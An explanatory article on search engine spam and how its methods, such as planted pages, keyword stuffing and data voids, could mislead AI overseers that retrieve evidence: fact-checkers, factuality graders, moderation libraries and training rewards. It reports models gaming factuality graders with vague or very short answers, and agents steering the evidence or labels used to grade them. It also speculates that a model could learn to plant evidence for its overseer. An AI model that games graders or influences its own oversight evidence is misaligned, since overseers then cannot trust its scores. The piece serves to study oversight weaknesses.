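# Search engine spam and AI oversight that relies on retrieved evidence

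## What search engine spam is and how retrieval works

Search engine spam is deliberate action meant to rank a web page higher in search results than its true value deserves. People have practised it since the mid-1990s, mostly for money, and search companies have fought it for about as long. Researchers have written extensively about how it works, how to detect it and what harm it does.

Research on search engine spam is now also relevant to some AI overseers. An overseer is an AI system that checks claims, answers or behaviour and returns a verdict, such as "supported" or "unsafe". If an overseer looks up evidence before it decides, anyone who can influence what it finds may be able to influence the verdict.

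### How a search engine finds and orders pages

A search engine answers queries from a stored copy of the web. In its guide to how Search works, Google divides the job into crawling, indexing and serving. A crawler is a program that downloads pages automatically. The web has no central register of pages, so the crawler finds many new ones by following links from pages it has already visited. Indexing software then analyses each page, groups pages with similar content, picks the most representative page of each group and may store the results in the index, a very large database. To serve a query, the engine looks for matching pages in the index and ranks them. Pages drop out at every stage, and Google does not guarantee that any given page will get through.

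Search engines usually order results by combining two scores. A relevance score measures how well a page matches a query, typically by comparing words. TF-IDF, the classic formula, rewards words that are frequent on the page and rare elsewhere. An importance score measures a page's standing regardless of the query. Search engines often infer it from links, as in PageRank, which treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. A hobbyist's page about removing moss from slate roofs may match a query on that topic perfectly but have almost no standing. The two parts are also called dynamic and static ranking, according to *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey of the field by Castillo and Davison (2010). A manipulator can try to raise either score, but links from respected pages are harder to get than words on one's own page.

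Only the top of the list matters much. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) cite a finding that about 80% of search users look at no more than the first three batches of results, with 10 to 20 links in each batch. AI systems usually have a stricter cut-off and read only the top k documents, where k is a fixed number such as 5 or 10.

### Embeddings and retrieval-augmented generation

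A retriever selects and orders documents from a body of documents called the corpus. A retriever that matches words can miss a page about heart attacks when the query is about myocardial infarction. Many newer retrievers therefore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, so that similar texts lie close together. The retriever computes an embedding for every document in advance and for each query as it arrives, then returns the documents whose embeddings best match the query's. A common measure of this match is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. For a query at (0.9, 0.1), a document at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a document at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18.

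A retriever can miss honest evidence even when nobody is manipulating the results, because squeezing a text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers, its embedding, loses information. Some of the resulting failures are mathematically unavoidable. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed that the length of the embedding limits how many different sets of documents can be the top k results for some query. In the extreme case of an embedding with one number, three documents sit on a line, and every query ranks them starting from one end or the other. No query can put the middle document first or return the two outer documents as its top two. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, which loosens the limit but doesn't remove it. Weller and colleagues built a test set of very simple queries based on this result,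 and state-of-the-art models failed on it. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, also describes "hidden" documents that cannot be the nearest neighbour of any query.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, joins a retriever to a language model, which then writes its answer with the retrieved documents as part of its input. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, computed an embedding for each, and retrieved the top k passages for every input. In one version of their system, the probability of an output y given an input x is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

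$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z|x)\,p(y|x,z)$$

The first factor is the weight the retriever gives the passage, and the second is the probability the language model gives the output after reading it. Suppose the retriever gives two passages weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives "supported" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second. The total probability of "supported" is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.69. In this design, a high-ranked passage counts for more than a low-ranked one even if the two are equally persuasive.

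Lewis and colleagues tested their system on a task similar to an overseer's job, labeling claims as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to settle from it. With retrieval, the system got 72.5% of the labels right, compared with 64.0% for a comparable language model without retrieval. They also found that replacing the stored documents with newer ones updates the system's answers. This is convenient for the operator, but it also lets someone who can add documents change the output without changing the model.

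Web search companies now run this kind of system at scale. In a guide announced in May 2026, Google explains that its AI search features retrieve pages through its ordinary index and ranking systems (Google, 2026). The features also use "query fan-out", in which the model writes several related queries of its own. For example, a question about a weedy lawn might lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Spam that gets past the ordinary ranking can therefore reach an AI answer too, possibly through a query that no user typed.

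### Boosting and hiding

The standard definition of spam comes from *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005), which applies the term to any deliberate human action meant to trigger "an unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance" for a page, given the page's true value. The paper's example is a search for "Kaiser pharmacy", an American health company's drugstores. The second result at a major search engine was a page on techdictionary.com. The site held a few lines of definitions, probably copied, and thousands of pages that repeated the same content and linked to dozens of others.

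Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), had defined web spam more narrowly, as pages that exist only to mislead search engines. By that definition, a useful page with purchased links is not spam, because it has a reason to exist apart from search engines. Under Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition, the links are still spam.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina sort spam techniques into two groups. Boosting techniques raise a page's ranking by targeting relevance, through the words in its text, title or address, or importance, through the links that point to it. Hiding techniques conceal the boosting from visitors and the search company's human editors, but don't raise the ranking by themselves. A spammer can print the extra words in the same colour as the background, redirect the browser to another page before the visitor sees the first, or serve the crawler a different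 page from the one people get (cloaking).

### Where optimisation ends and spam begins

The search engine optimisation (SEO) industry works to move pages up the search results, and its members have never agreed with researchers about which of their methods are spam. Some optimisers argued, in effect, that spam means raising a page for queries unrelated to its topic. On that view, a plumber with an accurate page about plumbing may collect links by any means and call it "ethical" optimisation. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina reject this view because the links raise the page's ranking without improving the page, which makes them spam under their definition. They accept that some optimisers help authors write clear, well-structured pages, but conclude that most engage in spamming.

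Their definition is hard to apply because somebody has to judge a page's true value. An earlier test avoids this problem. Castillo and Davison quote it from a 2001 taxonomy by Alan Perkins, who asked whether people would still do the thing if search engines did not exist. Used alone, this test would count sitemaps as spam, although they are lists of pages that site owners write for crawlers and that Google invites them to submit. Perkins therefore also exempted anything that a search engine has permitted in writing, which leaves the decision to the search companies. Castillo and Davison say these companies' public guidelines overlap only moderately.

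Intent is no easier to determine. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) describe a cluster of sites that repeatedly link to one another. The owners may have a real relationship, or they may want to raise each other's rank, and it is generally hard for an outsider to tell which. A site's quality doesn't settle whether it is spam either. Castillo and Davison treat spam and quality as separate questions, and mention that in 2006 Google temporarily removed bmw.de, the carmaker's German site, from its index, even though the site clearly had value.

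Google previously defined spam as web content designed to rank highly by deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems. The company's current policy defines spam as deceptive or manipulative techniques rather than content, and includes attempts to manipulate AI responses.

An overseer needs a different distinction, because a false page that ranks well without manipulation can harm a verdict much more than a true page with purchased links. The more useful category here is planted evidence, which is material that someone places in a corpus so that it will be retrieved and sway the reader or the overseer. Much of it will be spam by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition, but a planted page might not be if it needs no boost because few other pages address the query.

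### What a manipulator can reach

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also give a simple model that divides the web by how much control a manipulator has over each page. The manipulator has full control of "own" pages. Registering and hosting them costs money, so the model limits their number to n. "Accessible" pages belong to other people but accept some outside input, such as blog comments. Adding material to them takes effort, so the model limits the number the manipulator can use to m and assumes, for simplicity, that the manipulator can place at most one link on each. The remaining pages are "inaccessible", which means the manipulator can link to them but cannot change them.

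The model is about links, so it needs adjusting for systems that read what they retrieve. A comment on a respected forum helps a link spammer only through the link in it. But if a retriever can return the comment itself, the comment's text may be used as evidence and appears under the forum's name.

How pages divide among the three groups depends on the corpus. Castillo and Davison contrast the "open Web", where anyone can publish and quality can't be taken for granted, with a "closed Web" of a few carefully maintained collections that a search engine can trust. An outsider has no "own" pages in a well-kept closed collection and may have no "accessible" ones, but an overseer confined to that collection also loses any evidence that exists only outside it.

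### How common spam was

Researchers began to count spam in the early 2000s by manually inspecting samples from large crawls. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina collected the first three results below, and Ntoulas and colleagues added the fourth.

| Study | Source of the sample | Sample | Spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetterly and colleagues | 150 million URLs, crawled weekly from November 2002 to February 2003 | 751 pages | 61 (8.1%) |
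| Fetterly and colleagues | 429 million pages, crawled outward from Yahoo's home page, July to September 2002 | 535 pages | 37 (6.9%) |
| Gyöngyi and colleagues | 31 million sites in the AltaVista search engine's index, August 2003 | 748 sites | 135 (18%) |
| Ntoulas and colleagues | 105 million pages from the MSN Search crawler, August 2004 | 17,168 English pages | 2,364 (13.8%) |

The gap between 8.1% and 6.9% may be due to chance, since the margin of error on the first figure alone is about two percentage points. The 18% figure is harder to explain. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggest that spam may have grown between the crawls, that the crawlers chose pages differently, that people apply the word "spam" more or less broadly, and that the share of sites that are spam can differ from the share of pages, because spam sites may have more or fewer pages than honest ones.

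The sampling was also deliberately different. Gyöngyi and colleagues cared most about sites likely to appear high in results, so they sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided the list into 20 groups with equal total PageRank. The first group held 86 sites and the last held 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group, which made a site in the first about 58,000 times likelier to be sampled than a site in the last. The 18% figure excludes 252 of the 1,000 sites they drew, many because they were empty or no longer existed. Spam made up 13.5% of all 1,000. Because the sample was weighted heavily towards prominent sites, one can infer little about the average site from the 18% figure.

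From the first three results, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10 to 15% of the web's content was spam. This looks high compared with their two page samples, although the later figure of 13.8% from Ntoulas and colleagues falls within the range. Ntoulas and colleagues considered their figure conservative because the MSN crawler already discarded or downgraded some spam. They also found that the rate varied widely by domain. About 70% of the pages they sampled from .biz addresses were spam, but none from .edu addresses were.

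Averages like these probably understate how much spam searchers saw, because spammers aim for the top of the rankings. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. Castillo and Davison cite a separate study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 owed their position to link manipulation. On queries that spammers target, a system that reads only the top k results is exposed to the spam rate at the top of the rankings.

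### How the methods changed

Spammers have mostly targeted whatever signals search engines use to rank pages. In Castillo and Davison's account, they first stuffed the text and addresses of their own pages with keywords and generated pages by the million. When search engines began to count links, spammers built link farms, groups of pages that link to one another to raise a target page's ranking. Comment sections and wikis then let them put links on other people's sites. Some broke into sites, and Google's policies describe hackers who add whole pages, or links that the site's owner will struggle to spot. Spammers have mass-produced pages for as long as they have stuffed keywords, but generative AI has made it easier to produce readable text in bulk. In March 2024, Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against "scaled content abuse",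 which applies whether people or software do the writing. The same announcement covered the abuse of expired domains, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had described 19 years earlier. Most recently, spammers have targeted AI answers. On May 15, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google clarified that its existing spam rules also apply to AI responses in Search. Its guide for site owners specifically warns against writing a separate page for every query that the model might generate by fan-out.

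## How an AI overseer uses retrieved evidence and who gains from misleading it

An overseer that looks up evidence usually breaks an answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, judges them one by one and combines the results. A manipulator may be able to interfere at several of these steps, and which ones depends on who the manipulator is.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose an AI assistant writes of a fictional heat pump, "The Norvik 3 heat pump went on sale in 2024. It works at −30 °C." The overseer first splits this into claims it can check separately, replacing "It" with the pump's name so that the second claim makes sense on its own. Any claim the overseer fails to extract goes unchecked. The assistant has considerable influence over this step because it chose the wording, but outsiders have little.

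The overseer then needs a query. The simplest design uses the claim itself, as does the basic version of a fact-checker that Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* to find out which component causes which errors. Anyone who can guess the claim can then guess the query, and the pump's manufacturer could guess this one easily. More elaborate versions let a language model read the first results and write follow-up queries, which are harder to predict. Rewording the claim can also steer the search towards different evidence, as it did in several studies cited in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026).

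Retrieval comes next, and here anyone who can add documents to the corpus has some influence. Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker ranks passages once by matching words and once by comparing embeddings, then merges the two lists. Each passage d gets the score

$$\sum_{L \ni d} \frac{1}{60 + r_L(d)}$$

where r_L(d) is its position in list L, counting from zero. A passage ranked 20th in both lists scores 2/79, or about 0.025. A passage that tops one list and is missing from the other scores 1/60, or about 0.017. A planted page that only repeats the words of the query can therefore lose to a page that does moderately well on both measures.

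A second model then reads each of up to 40 candidate passages alongside the claim and re-ranks them. The judge, the language model that decides, receives at most eight. A planted passage can therefore do damage by pushing out an honest one, even if the judge discounts it. Claims that need several passages to verify are especially vulnerable. Pavlíček and colleagues give the example "The founder of Acme was born in France", which takes three passages to verify: one naming the founder, one naming her birthplace and one placing that town in France. If any of them drops out, the judge can't confirm the claim from the evidence.

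The judge then returns a verdict, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". At this point, a manipulator influences the judge through the text of the retrieved passages. But judges also make mistakes when the evidence is good. In one test, a system checked the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. It retrieved the right sentence, and the judge's written reasoning concluded that the sentence refuted the claim, but the judge entered "supported". An automatic check found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

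The judge does not always rely on the evidence, either. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They deleted the sentences a model had cited for its verdict, asked again, and repeated this for several rounds. A model that depended on the evidence should soon have switched to "not enough information", but off-the-shelf models often kept their verdict and cited some other sentence, or none. Some of the replacement sentences may have been valid evidence, since a document can support a claim in more than one place, but this becomes less likely with each round. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on what they had memorised in training. If so, they are presumably harder to mislead about well-known facts than about a new heat pump. The paper also presents a training method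 that teaches a model to abandon a verdict once its evidence is gone. This is desirable in a fact-checker, but it could also make the verdict follow planted evidence more closely.

Finally, the overseer combines its verdicts. Many graders score an answer by the share of its claims that pass. If nine out of ten pass, changing the one failing verdict raises the score from 90% to 100%. Under a stricter rule, where one bad claim fails the whole answer, the same change turns a failure into a pass.

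### How accurate fact-checkers and graders are

Automated fact-checkers usually check one claim at a time, often from news or politics. A common test is AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations had already investigated. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists verdict accuracy on AVeriTeC's development set as 72.4% for InFact, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 75.2% for HerO, which uses an open model. GPT-4o without any evidence scored 53.2%. Retrieval clearly helps, but the correct label for 61% of these claims is "refuted", so a program that always answered "refuted" would beat GPT-4o without evidence and come within 15 points of HerO.

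Competition organisers now use a stricter measure, which counts a verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 33.17% on this measure. Systems had to run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that applied the same principle to claims combining text and pictures, which the winner completed with a score of 54.55%.

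The size of the corpus affects accuracy even when nobody is manipulating the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues had a system check the same 293 claims twice. In the first test, the corpus held only evidence selected by human annotators, and a single search returned all the selected evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. In the second, the system had to search some 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC claims, large archives of web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and letting the system search repeatedly didn't recover the loss. Part of the drop on AVeriTeC may come from replacing the annotators' neat answers with raw page text.

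Graders of long answers apply the whole process to dozens of claims at once. An influential early one is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, from Wei and colleagues' 2024 paper *Long-form factuality in large language models*. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, SAFE uses a language model to split the answer into individual facts, sends web queries for each, judges each fact from the results and adds up a score. Its successors mostly tried to do this with fewer searches. VeriScore checks only claims that are verifiable in the first place. VeriFastScore, by Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, uses one small trained model to extract and judge all the claims together. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a model to group related claims, search only for groups it is unsure about, and reuse what it finds. They compared these graders on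 two test sets:

| Grader | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted, VeriFastScore data | Unsupported claims accepted, FaStFact-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer (8-billion-parameter model) | 3 | 42% | 36% |

Even the best of these accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, although nobody was trying to fool them. EAVer may also be easier to mislead because it runs three searches instead of 107. Each result bears on more claims, so one planted page could sway a whole group of verdicts. Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

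On research reports, SAFE tends to make the opposite mistake. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that it recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims, because graders that read search snippets often default to "unsupported" when they find nothing. A manipulator could get such a grader to reject a true claim just by keeping the evidence out of its search results. SAFE's overall accuracy on these reports was 55.9%. Huang and colleagues' own agent, which reads documents in more depth and asks follow-up questions, reached 83.4%, or 87.2% with a stronger model. The version that scored 83.4% cost about $1.16 per claim, and a single report can contain hundreds of claims.

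Checking each claim in a research report against the source it cites takes less work than searching for new evidence. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) argues that this tests whether the source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. Its grader instead searches the web for evidence on every statement.

### Moderation by precedent

Moderation classifiers decide whether a post or prompt breaks the rules. Some retrieve earlier cases with known labels to guide the decision. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier developed at Meta that finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, then gives all four to a language model that classifies the new prompt.

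Class-RAG's performance can depend heavily on the contents of its library. On an outside test set, it scored 0.229 out of 1 with its original library of 7,050 examples. When Chen, Shen and colleagues added examples from a second library of 1,691, without changing the model, the score rose to 0.791. Moderators can therefore correct the system within hours, and anyone else who managed to add examples might change it just as quickly.

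The retrieved cases decide the outcome directly in CaseLaw, which Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built at the social media company Xiaohongshu and describe in *Case as Judge*. Its library holds 40,000 labelled posts, or cases, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar to a new post. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its label only if the new post is at least that similar. The label with the most votes wins, and if no case qualifies, a human moderator decides. They tested the system on posts about conflict between men and women, with four levels of risk. On average, 84.6% of the posts it assigned to a level belonged there (precision), and it found 83.9% of the posts that belonged to a level (recall).

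Voting makes duplicates a problem. Lu and colleagues kept the library's size fixed and raised the share of cases that had near-duplicates from zero to 75%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 83.8 to 69.5. They were studying ordinary redundancy, but a manipulator who could add many copies of a case could exploit the same effect. Class-RAG gives some protection because it always retrieves two safe and two unsafe examples, so adding many safe examples can't reduce the number of unsafe ones it retrieves.

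### When the verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader retrieves evidence to score answers, the contents of the corpus it searches affect what the model learns.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two small models this way. Their grader compares an answer y to a prompt x with stored web pages, and gives a reward of

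$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it finds no contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The training also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. After training, the share of wrong claims in the larger model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, mainly because the model learned to say "I don't know". Its average score on ten tests of general ability barely changed.

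However, the method rewards whatever the grader accepts and has no way to reward truth directly. It compares several answers to the same prompt, subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the grader passes one answer out of four, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so training pushes towards the passing answer with a weight of 1.73 and away from each of the others with a weight of 0.58. These weights are the same whether the passing answer is true or contains an error the grader missed.

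Researchers have seen models exploit this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used VeriScore as the reward, the model drifted towards true but irrelevant facts and statements too general to be wrong. Its score on a test of overall answer quality dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. The model also exploited their own reward, by writing very short answers, when they made the penalty for drifting too weak. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) had warned that models can raise a factuality score by giving less detail. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that the usual remedy is to add terms for detail and relevance to the reward. In all these cases the models could change their answers but not the evidence.

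Under the contradiction rule, an invented detail also earns full reward if no retrieved page mentions it. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding prompts for which they found fewer than three pages.

The time and number of searches required limit how much live searching these rewards can do. Rajendhran and colleagues report that earlier graders can take over 100 seconds per answer, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts about 33 to 52 searches per answer for two of them. The method it proposes does no searching during training and relies on checklists and reward models prepared beforehand. Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten pages per prompt in advance. A page planted early enough to be collected is available every time its prompt comes up, but later pages can't affect the run.

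### Who can write to the corpus

A manipulator's opportunities depend heavily on where the evidence comes from.

| Corpus | Who can add to it | Systems that use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open web | Anyone | SAFE, DeepFact's agent |
| Curated library | The operator's staff, and outsiders whose material the staff admit | Class-RAG, CaseLaw |
| Records that the overseen system helps to write | The overseen system, sometimes subject to review | DeepFact's benchmark |

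Real collections don't always fit a single category. The AVeriTeC organisers freeze a list of about 1,000 web addresses for each claim and exclude pages that appeared after the claim, so nobody can plant a page in response to it. But most of the addresses come from ordinary Google searches, and the most common domains include Reddit and Wikipedia, which both accept outside contributions.

CaseLaw's library also includes material from outsiders, because it grows from the posts the system has moderated. Lu and colleagues keep new cases in a separate store until human moderators have checked a sample. A batch can join the library if the moderators agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. That should stop a badly mislabelled batch, but a few bad cases in an otherwise good batch could get through.

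An AI system can influence the evidence used to oversee it without writing any of that evidence. In *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI search agents, the grader searches the web for each claim but also treats the pages the agent cited as key sources, so the agent helps choose the evidence for its own grade. A monitor that judged an agent's conduct by reading the agent's own notes would be even easier to mislead, because the agent would have written the evidence itself.

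DeepFact's benchmark goes furthest by letting a model under evaluation challenge the labels used to score it. The model can submit evidence for a change, and an auditor decides before anyone scores the model. There is good reason to allow this, because the labels come from experts, and Huang and colleagues found that experts working alone got only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims right, even in their own fields. After three rounds of this process with human auditors, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. But when an expert had been right and the agent was wrong, the agent persuaded the expert to abandon the correct answer about one time in six. Huang and colleagues plan to leave most future audits to AI agents. They acknowledge that repeated revisions could tune the benchmark to the tendencies of the models involved, and will have experts re-check it once revisions exceed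 5% of the verdicts.

### Who stands to gain

Sellers have the longest record of manipulating search results, since most search spam has been commercial. The maker of the Norvik 3 would like an overseer to find its claim "supported", while a rival would prefer "refuted". We infer that sellers will target overseers from how they have treated search engines.

Political actors want some claims to pass and others to fail, and sometimes a verdict of "not enough information" is enough for them. Wei, Hu and colleagues catalogue many studies in which researchers changed a system's output by fabricating evidence or inserting documents into a corpus. These experiments show that the method can work, but not how often political groups use it against fact-checkers.

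Developers benefit when their models score well, and they may know a public benchmark's questions and grading method in advance. This gives them a motive and an opportunity to place pages that support their models' answers where the grader will look. None of the grading studies above reports a developer doing so.

Training supplies the pressure to mislead the overseer, so the overseen model needs no motive in the human sense. Models have been observed learning to write whatever a grader passes, including vague or very short answers. A model could also learn to influence the evidence, but this is an inference. The model would have to be able to write somewhere the grader reads, and doing so would have to improve its reward during training. Chen, Asai and colleagues' models met neither condition, but an agent that can post online or edit shared files might meet both.

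### How this differs from web search

Search companies' experience may not carry over where the two settings differ, and four differences matter most:

- No human sees a results page. A searcher can skip an odd-looking result or report it. An overseer reads whatever reaches its top k, and may leave no one in a position to notice that the page was strange.
- One verdict may be worth a great deal. A search spammer typically needs many visitors, whereas a single verdict could settle whether a developer releases a model or a platform removes a post.
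- Queries may be predictable. Overseers that search for the claim itself, or that grade the same benchmark questions repeatedly, make it easier to prepare evidence in advance. Follow-up queries written by a language model are less certain targets.
- Errors can feed back. A bad search result usually misleads the people who read it. A bad verdict can also become a training reward, a precedent in a case library or a revised benchmark label, and go on to affect later verdicts after the planted page has gone.

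## Text written to be retrieved, and how it is detected

A planted page can affect a verdict only if the retriever returns it, so its author has to write for the retriever as well as for the reader. Early spammers stuffed their pages with keywords, which made the text so unlike ordinary writing that simple statistics could detect many of them. Language models can now produce pages that closely match a query and read like ordinary prose, which most of those statistics fail to detect.

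### How word matching rewards repetition

TF-IDF scores a page p for a query q by adding up a contribution from every word t that the two share:

$$\text{TFIDF}(p,q) = \sum_{t \in p,\ t \in q} \text{TF}(t) \cdot \text{IDF}(t)$$

TF, or term frequency, is the share of the page's words that are t. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words. In its simplest form, it is the number of documents in the collection divided by the number that contain t, though many systems use the logarithm of this ratio.

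In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, "apple" accounts for 6 of a page's 30 words and occurs in 4 of the 40 documents in the collection. Its TF is therefore 0.2, its IDF is 10 and the page's score for the word is 2, their product. If the page's owner adds "apple" six more times, it accounts for 12 of 36 words and the score rises to about 3.3, although the page gives no more information about apples. Each repetition adds less than the one before because it also lengthens the page. A page containing only the word "apple" would score 10, the maximum.

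Spammers have little influence over IDF, which depends on the whole collection, but they control the wording of their own pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe four ways spammers have used this control. Repetition raises a page's score for a few chosen words. Dumping adds many unrelated words, sometimes an entire dictionary, so that the page gets at least some score on a huge range of queries. Weaving scatters spam terms through copied text, such as a news article, which also hides the repetition from filters that look for it. Stitching joins sentences from different sources into a page that may match queries on any of their topics.

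*Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes a large number of spam pages that came from a handful of web servers in Germany. A program had stitched each page together from grammatical German sentences drawn from a large collection.

The position of a word matters too. Search engines usually give extra weight to words in a page's title, so spammers put keywords there. They also filled the "meta tags", a hidden part of the page meant for describing its contents, with so many keywords that by 2005 search engines gave the tags low priority or ignored them. The clickable words of a link can raise the relevance score of the page it leads to.

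### What changes when retrievers compare embeddings

When a retriever compares embeddings instead of counting words, repeating a word doesn't raise a page's score by a fixed amount. A planted page mainly has to be about the right subject, and a fluent paragraph usually conveys the subject better than a list of keywords.

Embeddings also capture things other than meaning. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) cites studies in which embedding retrievers ranked passages partly by length, the position of particular terms and the formality of the style. An author can change all of these without changing what the passage claims.

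Word matching is also still in use. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) lists BM25, a successor to TF-IDF, as one of two retrievers for search agents on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. Some systems, like Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker, combine both methods.

### Data voids

A search for an obscure phrase may match only two or three pages, so a spam page that contains the phrase will appear near the top even if its relevance and importance scores are low. A common phrase may match millions of pages, and a spam page would have to outrank nearly all of them before anyone read it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina say the small number of competing pages is why dumping works on queries with rare words, and why weaving works when few other pages cover the topic of the copied text.

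Rare queries are easy to capture because few pages compete for them, not because rare words have a high IDF. For a one-word query, IDF multiplies every matching page's score by the same number, so it can't change their order.

A query for which little honest material exists is a data void, and a few planted pages can dominate its results. Suppose an overseer's judge reads eight passages. If 500 honest passages address the claim, a planted one has to outrank at least 493 of them to be among the eight. If only three do, a planted passage can rank below all of them and still be read, and five planted passages would outnumber the honest ones. An embedding retriever normally returns a full set of passages even when most are off the subject, but a planted passage on the subject should outrank those easily.

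Overseers probably encounter data voids more often than human searchers do. They split answers into single claims, which produces narrow queries, such as one about the lowest working temperature of the Norvik 3. New products and recent events are likely to be voids because few people have written about them yet. A manipulator can also create a void by inventing a name or an event that honest authors have had no reason to mention.

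In a data void, where few relevant pages exist, the correct verdict on a claim is usually "not enough information", but a single planted page may be enough to make an overseer answer "supported" instead. The overseer could guard against this by checking how many relevant passages it found before it decides, though a manipulator could hide the shortage by planting enough pages.

### Pages that stand out statistically

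Writing thousands of spam pages by hand is slow, so spammers used programs, and the programs of the early 2000s left traces. Fetterly and colleagues looked for these traces in their 2004 study. They examined how properties such as links, content and rate of change varied across the web, and found that pages with extreme values, or outliers, were very likely to be spam. Manasse, Fetterly and Najork (2006), in *Content evaluation*, a patent application they had filed in 2004, describe the outliers in more detail. Some of the most telling were:

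| Property | Suspicious value | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host name (the site part of a web address) | Many dots, dashes and digits | A program made up the name |
| Host names at one numerical internet address | Thousands or millions | One machine is posing as many sites |
| Host names a page links to, divided by the machines behind them | A high ratio | Links that seem to endorse independent sites all lead to one operator |
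| Word counts of the pages on one server | Almost no variation | A template produced all the pages |

For example, a page that links to 40 host names on two machines has a ratio of 20 on the third measure. The researchers also looked for large clusters of nearly identical pages. They proposed running the checks while building the index, so searchers would not have to wait for them.

An outlier can be legitimate. For example, an address with thousands of host names may belong to a community site that gives each member their own host name. The patent application therefore suggests examining outliers further, and lists ranking the pages lower as an alternative to removing them.

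### Combining weak signs in a classifier

Ntoulas and colleagues, who included the same three researchers, concentrated on the text. They tested several features on 17,168 pages they had labelled by hand, 2,364 of which were spam. Pages with at least 24 words in the title were more likely to be spam than not, but only 1.2% of pages had such long titles. All the sampled pages with an average word length of ten characters were spam. Some spammers ran words together, as in "freepictures", to match searches that left out the space. Repetitive text compresses well, and 70% of the pages that compressed to a quarter of their size or less were spam.

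A more elaborate feature measured how common a page's word sequences were. A page with k overlapping sequences of n words gets the score

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \log P(w_{i+1} \cdots w_{i+n})$$

where P is the sequence's share of all n-word sequences in the collection. With n = 3, spam was most common at the two extremes. Very low scores probably came from pages that repeated themselves, and very high scores from words thrown together at random.

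No feature worked well enough alone. The best, compressibility, caught 660 of the 2,364 spam pages and wrongly flagged 364 legitimate ones. Ntoulas and colleagues then combined all the features by training a decision tree, a flow chart of tests that a program learns from labelled examples. It caught 1,940 spam pages with the same number of false alarms. Their best classifier combined the votes of ten trees trained in sequence, each giving extra weight to the pages that the previous tree had misclassified. It caught 2,037 spam pages, or 86.2%.

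### The base-rate problem

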